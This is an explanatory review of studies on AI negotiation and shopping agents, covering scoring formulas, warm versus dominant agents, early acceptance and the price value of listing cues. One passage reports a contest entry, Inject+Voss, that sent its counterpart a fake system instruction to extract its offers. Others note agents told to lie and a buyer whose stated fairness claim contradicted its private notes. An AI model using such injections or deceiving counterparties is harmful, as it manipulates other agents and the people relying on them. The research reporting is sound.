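The weights come from a survey of 180 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read 20 pairs of negotiations between models. In ten pairs, both buyers got the product they wanted, usually at different prices. In the other ten, the buyers ended up with different products. For each pair, participants chose which negotiation looked better for the buyer, which was closer to a real decision, and which had the better strategy.

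Oh and colleagues fitted the weights with a Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. They picked the weights that made the participants' choices most likely, then scaled them to add up to 3. MERIT predicted the choices better than profit did, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

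Most of this improvement probably comes from the pairs with different products. When two buyers get the same camera from the same starting position, the cheaper deal scores higher on both MERIT and profit. The acquisition ratio adds information only when one buyer gets the wrong camera. The survey is therefore good evidence that people care about getting the right product, but it gives little information on whether they care about anything other than product and price.

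An attention check may have narrowed the results further. The researchers kept only participants who gave the expected answer about which deal favoured the buyer in at least seven of the first ten pairs. In their published example, the same DSLR sells for $500 in one negotiation and $450 in the other. If the expected answer was always the cheaper deal, the check would have removed people who consistently preferred a gentler one.

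The fitted weights can also be converted into dollar amounts. In a scenario with several cameras, a buyer with a $550 budget wants a DSLR that cost the seller $500 and is listed at $750. The film camera's lower acquisition ratio reduces the score by as much as paying about $20 more for the DSLR would. That seems a very small penalty for buying the wrong kind of camera. One reason is that the DSLR's cost is only $50 below the budget, so each dollar has a large effect on the score. The similarity measure also leaves out running costs, so a camera with expensive batteries could score as well as one with cheap ones.

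Negotiation power raises the buyer's score when the seller opens at a higher price. If the seller of the $450 camera had opened at $650 instead of $550, the score would have risen from 2.20 to 2.32 for the same camera at the same price. Including negotiation power could make the score more human, since people may well feel better about a larger discount. But it also lets a seller make a deal look better by starting higher. Similarly, GPT-4o buyers often reported more satisfaction after paying more to a seller who used anchoring.

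MERIT includes the seller's share only as money the buyer failed to take, and it has no term for future dealings. The survey couldn't have supplied a weight for the seller's share because its questions asked about the buyer's point of view.

When Oh and colleagues gave agents the formula as a guide, the agents' reasoning dealt more with the seller. In ten negotiations, 26% of the sentences in GPT-4o's private reasoning were about the seller's costs, profits or likely moves, compared with 2% without the formula. But the agents used their cost estimates to push the price closer to cost. When a separate prompt was used only to have the buyer consider the seller's cost, flexibility and likely reactions, GPT-4o's MERIT score rose from 1.12 to 1.64, slightly more than with the formula (1.61). The improvement therefore didn't depend on telling the agent what people prefer.

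### Warm and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which MIT researchers invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent and had the agents bargain against one another. The contest scored the impression that agents left on the other side. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. The first version of the paper covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The journal version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

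The agents negotiated a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. Whatever one side gained on the chair's price, the other lost. The rental and job negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on the ones they cared less about.

GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pursuit of one's own interests). An entry called The Art of the Deal, with instructions to lie and win at all costs, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. Another, Therapist 2.0, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

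The table compares agents with a warmth of 0 to agents with a warmth of 100, all with a dominance of 50, using the relationships that Vaccaro and colleagues estimated in the first version.

| Outcome | Chair | Rental and job |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 55% → 73% | 57% → 73% |
| Agent's own result, all negotiations | no clear effect | about 21% higher |
| Agent's own result, deals only | no clear effect | about 3% lower |
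| Counterpart's satisfaction (out of 7), all negotiations | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Counterpart's satisfaction, deals only | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Warm agents did better mainly because fewer of their negotiations failed. In the rental and job negotiations, they got slightly worse terms when they reached a deal, but the extra deals more than made up for it. Dominance had no measurable effect on the chance of a deal. Raising an agent's dominance from 0 to 100 improved its own result in rental and job deals by about 2%, and slightly reduced what the two sides gained together.

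According to the paper's abstract, warm agents claimed less value within deals and dominant agents claimed more. But neither effect was statistically significant for the chair, the case closest to an ordinary purchase. The contest therefore provides no clear evidence that using a friendly agent raises the price a buyer pays.

The participants chose their own instructions, so warm agents may have had better instructions in other ways. One entry that scored 0 for warmth just told the agent to be "the worst negotiator possible". *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes setting warmth and dominance directly and varying them in small steps. One way to do this would be to add or remove friendly phrases in otherwise identical instructions.

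### When the satisfied party is a model

Vaccaro and colleagues measured satisfaction with the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire designed for human negotiators. It covers feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. When the counterpart was a model, the model filled it in. People also bargained against the agents in a separate part of the contest, and the correlation between human and model ratings was 0.54. The two sets of ratings are clearly related, but one accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other.

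The ratings also barely depend on how good the deal was. Among chair negotiations that ended in a deal, ratings typically varied by only about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, although prices varied widely. Almost all of warmth's effect on satisfaction disappears when the comparison includes only negotiations that ended in a deal. This could be partly because badly treated counterparts had already walked away. Still, the model's rating seems to reflect mainly whether it got a deal. A buyer agent trained to raise this score would learn to close more deals and might learn nothing about treating sellers well.

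The counterparts' behavior is better evidence than their questionnaire answers. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, so it also struggled to claim value for itself. But Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that someone with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold or disrespectful. A small seller that depends on one large customer could do so, and this wouldn't show that the customer had treated it fairly.

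Inject+Voss, the entry that claimed the most value in the contest, cheated by sending its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked for three offers, ranging from the counterpart's opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. It then used the answer to press for better terms. It ranked in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction. The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. So an agent can drive a hard bargain and still score high on satisfaction, at least when models do the rating.

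An agent can also be warm without being fair. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. Another warm entry, Mr. Nice Guy, had instructions to offer favours such as building the other side a free website. If a shopping agent made such an offer, its user might have to do the work.

### Scoring the seller's share and the next deal

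These studies show that researchers can score agreement, joint gains, price, whether the buyer got the right item, and a counterpart's stated satisfaction. None of the three studies scores the seller's share separately, though AgoraBench already has the numbers to do so. An evenness term could be 1 when the two sides split the surplus equally and fall steadily to 0 when either side takes everything. For the single camera, it would be 1 at $450 and 0 at $400 or $500. Adding this term to MERIT with any weight above about 0.8 would make $450 the best price instead of $400. That threshold is slightly below the smallest of MERIT's three existing weights, so $450 could score best even if people cared no more about evenness than about the price or the product.

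A new survey could estimate the weight by showing people both sides' gains and asking which deal they would want an agent to make for them. It should include buyers who expect to meet the seller again, because the Mechanical Turk participants judged purchases between strangers.

Future dealings are harder to score because scoring them requires at least a second negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues leave repeated bargaining to later work, and the people in the trading game didn't know whether they had the same partners in their second game. In *Value-based large language model agent simulation for mutual evaluation of trust*, models rate their trust in and closeness to each other after a conversation, but the conversation doesn't involve a purchase. Those ratings may also be as uninformative as the ones in the contest.

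A more direct measure would be the price the seller asks next time. Suppose human sellers charged a returning buyer $15 more for each later camera if that buyer had paid $410 for the first one instead of $450. The buyer would save $40 on the first camera but be $5 worse off after three more purchases. No one seems to have published such a test with buyer agents, so there is no estimate of the value of goodwill to compare with the savings from a lower price.

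## Did the agents drop the wider criterion, or were they never given it?

A buyer agent may ignore goodwill because nobody told it to consider goodwill, or because it was told to and disregarded the instruction. Clearer instructions would help only in the first case. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes agents as carrying an imperfect version of their users' preferences into the market. Most of the experiments had no real users, so a preference existed only if the researchers wrote it into the instructions.

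| Experiment | Instruction to the agent | What it could see | What it did | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, restaurant meals | Meet every requirement at the lowest price | The average price, and whatever it searched for or asked | Took the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time | Value to the customer minus price |
| Takenami and colleagues, second-hand goods | Aim for a target price, but pay more for a very good item or perks | Its own target and the seller's messages | Paid more when the seller used anchoring | How close the price was to the target |
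| Zhu and colleagues, cars and other goods | Pay the lowest possible price within budget | The retail price and its budget, but not the seller's cost | Often settled once the price fitted the budget | Discount from the retail price |
| Priyanshu and colleagues, flights | Recommend five flights, in some runs the cheapest | The catalogue, and the user's finances if it looked them up | Recommended dearer flights to richer users | Price gap between rich and poor users |
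| Tool-Lab, coffee | Find the lowest price per weight, or a vaguer goal | Only the details it requested | Often skipped the weight when the goal was vague and requests cost $10 | Whether it chose the lowest unit price |
| Liu and colleagues, Amazon products | Spend as little money as possible | The list price and its budget, but not the seller's cost | After training, took 84% of the surplus | The buyer's share of the surplus |
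| Qian and colleagues, coloured chips | Make as much money as possible and never propose a losing trade | Everyone's chips, but only its own values | GPT-4o often gave more chips than it asked for | Money gained |
| Project Deal, colleagues' belongings | Follow the user's wishes from a short interview | Listings and messages on Slack | Got better prices with a stronger model | Prices, and users' ratings of the deals |

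Project Deal was the only experiment where the instructions could include requests for kindness or goodwill, and Anthropic didn't report whether agents acted on them. The other seven experiments gave agents no reason to care about the seller's share or the next purchase, so agents that ignored these hadn't dropped a criterion they'd been given.

Some agents did fail at the narrower goals they had. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended expensive flights to rich users who wanted the cheapest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed losing trades despite being told not to. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. The behaviour in the table has at least four possible explanations, none of which covers every row.

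### Asking only for a low price

The instructions and the reward explain almost all of the trained cologne buyer's behavior. Before its first bid, it wrote in its private notes that it would "drive the price down aggressively". The prompt in the car negotiations also described the buyer as a "cost-sensitive, realistic and goal-driven negotiator", according to *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

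But an instruction to pay little can't explain why agents paid too much. Some car-buying agents paid more than the list price, and the restaurant agents rarely waited to see if a cheaper proposal would come.

Agents also don't always choose the lowest price when they have no instructions about it. In the hotel experiment, Kireyev asked the models to choose a room without giving them a system prompt or any hint of what the traveller cared about. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. For a room costing about $250, the 20 models with reliable estimates would pay between $68 and $1,071 more a night, depending on the model, for one extra point of guest rating on a ten-point scale. Studies of human bookings and hotel prices estimate the value of the same point at between $0 and about $61.

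The comparison is rough because the human figures come from real hotel markets rather than from these choices. Still, models that pay this much for quality without any prompting do not consider only price. The narrow focus on price in the bargaining experiments probably came from the instructions.

### Stopping at the first passable offer

Early stopping best explains the behavior of the restaurant agents and of the car buyers that accepted as soon as the price fitted the budget.

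Sellers can also accept an offer without checking for a better one. In the July study by Liu and colleagues, an untrained seller was selling a stroller caddy that had cost it $18.75. One buyer offered $19, and the seller accepted for a profit of 25 cents, reasoning privately that it could "secure a positive reward immediately". It never wrote to the other two buyers, one of which had a budget of $40.11. This is a single transcript from a mid-sized model, but the seller's stated reason matches what it did unusually well.

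But early stopping can't explain the flight results. Agents for rich and poor users had the same catalogue, so stopping early should have affected both groups equally. Some agents also keep going when they have a reason to. Takenami and colleagues compared GPT-4o and o1 as apartment buyers after warning both about anchoring. In one negotiation, the seller opened at $2,850 and GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 kept bargaining towards its own target of $1,530. o1 paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of the 50 cases they examined.

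Taking the first offer is a different failure from taking the lowest price, and correcting one can cause the other. In the printer example, an agent that takes the first offer buys A for $230. If its developer tells it to wait for all the offers and buy the cheapest, it buys B for $180. The total cost rises from $380 to $465, but an experimenter who scored only the sticker price would record a $50 improvement.

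A shop that replies quickly can charge an agent that takes the first offer almost anything up to the user's limit, but it has to cut its margin to sell to an agent that picks the lowest price. Average prices can hide both habits. If half the agents paid $230 and half paid $180, the average would be $205, close to the $210 that split the surplus evenly at shop C, even though no agent had aimed for an even split.

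### The cost of looking further

Tool-Lab is the only experiment in the table that varied the charge for requesting information. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* reports that charging did far more harm when the goal was vague than when it named price per weight. With a vague goal, the agent had to work out for itself what to look for.

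Cost explains the restaurant and car results less well, because extra messages and rounds didn't lower an agent's score in either experiment.

Comparing more options may still take extra computation. Wadi and Ma found in their experiment on listing order that position affected agents' final choices mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort. A model that reasons briefly may rely on position to avoid the work of comparing everything. If so, restaurant agents running at high effort should wait for more proposals, which would be easy to check.

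### A habit of agreeing

To explain GPT-4o's generous chip trades, Qian and colleagues suggested that training on cooperative conversations may make chat models too willing to close a deal. This would also fit a result in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TERMS-Bench. The leading models nearly all reached a deal when one was possible but differed in how much of the surplus they got.

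A high deal rate can be bad for the user. A buyer's average gain per negotiation is its chance of a deal multiplied by its average gain per deal. An agent that closes 95% of its negotiations and gains $20 per deal averages $19 per negotiation, while one that closes 60% and gains $50 per deal averages $30.

Other evidence suggests that the agents' willingness to agree is not a strong habit. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned each buyer and seller one of six emotions and had five models bargain over 350 products. Happy buyers reached a deal in 28.91% of negotiations and angry buyers in 0.39%. If training had produced a strong habit of agreeing, an instruction to be angry should not have removed it almost entirely. Happy buyers should also have reached deals more often, unless many of the budgets ruled out a deal. Happy buyers got worse prices than fearful ones, so agreeable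 buyers may still pay more, even if instructions can easily change how agreeable they are.

A better test uses negotiations that ought to fail. Suppose a shop paid $270 for a printer and the user's limit is $250. An agent that is merely bad at haggling can still walk away, but one with a strong habit of agreeing will sometimes pay more than $250. Zhang and colleagues include such cases and count every agreement in them as an error. To show that training causes this habit, researchers would also need to compare the same model before and after it was trained to be a pleasant assistant, which none of the experiments in the table does.

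### Measuring what a choice depends on

It is easier to find out what an agent's choices depend on than why they depend on it. The basic method is to change one feature while keeping everything else about two offers the same, including the price, and see whether the agent's choices change.

Several groups have built tools for this. ABxLab, from the MIT Media Lab, alters a web page before the agent sees it, for example by changing a price or rating or adding a sales message. Its developers have used it to test 17 models in more than 80,000 experiments. In work described by Columbia Business School, researchers built a mock shop with eight products in a grid and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and badges.

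These experiments can show that a feature matters to the agents, but the share of choices it wins doesn't reliably show how much it matters. In the test of fake bargains, listings with a full refund got only 4% of purchases on the honest shelves. A better-rated listing was always available, so the agents might have valued a refund at $1 or at $10. Measuring how much more they would pay for a listing with a refund would settle this.

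### *A Cue's Hidden Price*

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure price-equivalents for the sentences that sellers put in their listings. In each trial of their October study, they ask a model which of two products with the same price, rating and specifications it would recommend. One product's description ends with an extra sentence, the cue. They then raise the price of the product with the cue in steps, up to 26% above the other. The price-equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses that product half the time.

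The cue appears equally often on each product and in each position, so a model's preference for a particular product or for the first position doesn't count as an effect of the cue. Each test of one cue uses six pairs of products, eight price levels and 24 repetitions, which makes 1,152 trials. The full study has 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines.

These are some of GPT-4o's results for headphones. The last column converts the premium into dollars for a $130 pair.

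| Sentence in the listing | Chosen at equal prices | Price-equivalent | On a $130 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% | $17 |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | about 100% | 2.0% | $3 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | $2 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% | $29 |

At equal prices, the best-seller claim and the serial number look equally persuasive, but the claim can offset a price difference about six times as large. The sentence about low stock wins more often than the one about buyers who keep the product, yet a $2 price difference cancels its effect.

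A positive price-equivalent doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. If 10,000 people bought the headphones, that is some evidence that they are good. The last row is harder to defend, because both listings stated the same fact. One said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns the product, and GPT-4o would pay $29 more for the product whose listing worded this positively.

The method can also express the advantage of being first on the page as a price premium. That premium was at most 3.2% for the models that respond strongly to price, but 14% for GPT-4o mini. Nova Micro, a weaker model, kept choosing the first product even at a premium of more than 80%.

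Models are hard to compare because a cue's price-equivalent depends on how strongly a model responds to price as well as to the cue. An expert's recommendation had a price-equivalent of 19.8% for GPT-4o and only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Claude Sonnet also favoured the recommended product at equal prices, but it switched to another product for a small saving. Buecheler and colleagues therefore also test each model's response to price without any cue.

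The exact percentages are uncertain. The figure for the best-seller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and rewording the request moved the values of strong cues by up to about 8 percentage points. The main model is also old, and newer models may respond differently. In the restaurant market, fake awards and invented customer numbers raised GPT-4o's payments to dishonest businesses but had little effect on GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the cues concerned a fair margin or a seller the user already knew, but the method would work for those too.

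### When trust is worth 50 cents

Researchers can also estimate a price-equivalent from many choices at different prices. They usually work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an agent chooses an offer to the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and higher values mean a greater chance.

Suppose that each extra dollar lowers an offer's log-odds by 0.10, and that coming from a seller the user trusts raises them by 0.05. The value of trust to the agent is then:

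0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 dollars, or 50 cents

Suppose the user had told the agent that buying from the trusted seller was worth $20. An agent that used this value would raise the log-odds of choosing that seller by 20 × 0.10 = 2. The table compares the two agents when an unfamiliar shop offers the same printer for $210.

| Trusted seller's price | Chance that this agent buys from it | Chance if trust were worth $20 to the agent |
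|---|---|---|
| $210 | 51% | 88% |
| $220 | 28% | 73% |
| $230 | 12% | 50% |

Suppose the user has told the agent that they would pay up to $20 more for a trusted seller. When that seller charges $220, only $10 more than the alternative, an agent that usually picks the cheaper offer is not following the user's instructions. If the user never mentioned the $20, the same choices would show only that the agent's default differs from what the user wanted.

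Dividing one effect by the other also separates an agent's preferences from its consistency. If both effects were twice as large, the agent would choose more predictably, but trust would still be worth 50 cents. Kireyev used the same kind of ratio to value hotel ratings, and found that one point was worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $222 to its Mini version and $500 to Nano. A user who switched from GPT-5.4 to either cheaper version would therefore get an agent willing to pay more for a higher-rated hotel.

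The wording of the task affects these values. Adding a description of the client roughly tripled the value of a rating point for Gemma2 9B, from $70 to $215. Asking the model to reason before answering cut the value for Phi-4 Mini to about a seventh, from $1,020 to $147. Wording effects of that size would not explain the fortyfold gap between 50 cents and $20.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that gives agents otherwise identical tasks and asks for a fair price in one, a low price in another and the lowest total cost in a third. Each task could use three shops and the same 5,000 pages to print, with all the figures visible to the agent.

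| Shop | Price | Toner | Total cost | Shop's own cost | History with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $185 | $250 | $435 | $110 | none |
| E | $215 | $150 | $365 | $130 | none |
| F | $220 | $150 | $370 | $190 | repaired the last printer |

A request for a low price points to D, one for the lowest total cost points to E, and one for a fair price arguably points to F. If the user would pay up to $250, F's price splits the surplus evenly, while with E the user keeps $85 of a $120 surplus. People might disagree about F, so the researchers should first give people the same choices.

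The researchers would then swap the margins and histories between shops and change the order of the offers. They could measure how much F's history and small margin together are worth to the agent in money by raising F's price until the agent chose E half the time. F's cost would have to rise by the same amount to keep its margin the same. Varying the history and the margin separately would show how much each is worth.

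If those values were close to zero whether the user asked for a fair price or a low one, the agent would be treating "fair" as "low" even though it had all the information it needed. If they were much higher when the user asked for a fair price, the agent could use a wider criterion when asked, and the instructions would be the most likely cause of the narrow behaviour in earlier experiments.

In some runs, the shop's cost and history should be harder to find, like the delivery deadline in the purchasing study by Wang and colleagues. In that study, the person delegating the purchase leaves out the deadline, and each search returns six documents, such as old drafts and supplier recommendations, which may or may not include it. Hiding the repair history among similar documents would show whether agents look for it, while the runs with everything visible would show whether they use it.

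The agent's explanations need a separate check. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles models state when asked general questions from those their choices reveal in concrete situations. Researchers could first ask the agent how much extra it would pay for F's history, then compare its answer with the price-equivalent. If the agent later named the history as its reason for choosing F, they could delete the history and repeat the choice. If it still chose F just as often, it probably had another reason.

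An agent's explanation to the seller is even less reliable. The trained cologne buyer told the seller that $25 was fair, but in its private notes, which Liu and colleagues published, it called the offer "a strategic move to test their flexibility".

The closest existing test used fake Christmas bargains and appears in Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. It varied the wording of the request while keeping the products the same, and compared the agents' written doubts with their purchases. But no request mentioned fairness, and the agents had no information about the sellers' costs or any history with the user. Tool-Lab also varied the wording, but both of its goals concerned getting good value for the buyer.

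The full experiment would take only 13,824 trials per model, about an eighth of the number that Buecheler and colleagues ran. Three requests, two margins and two histories make 12 combinations, and each would get 1,152 trials, as in *A Cue's Hidden Price*.
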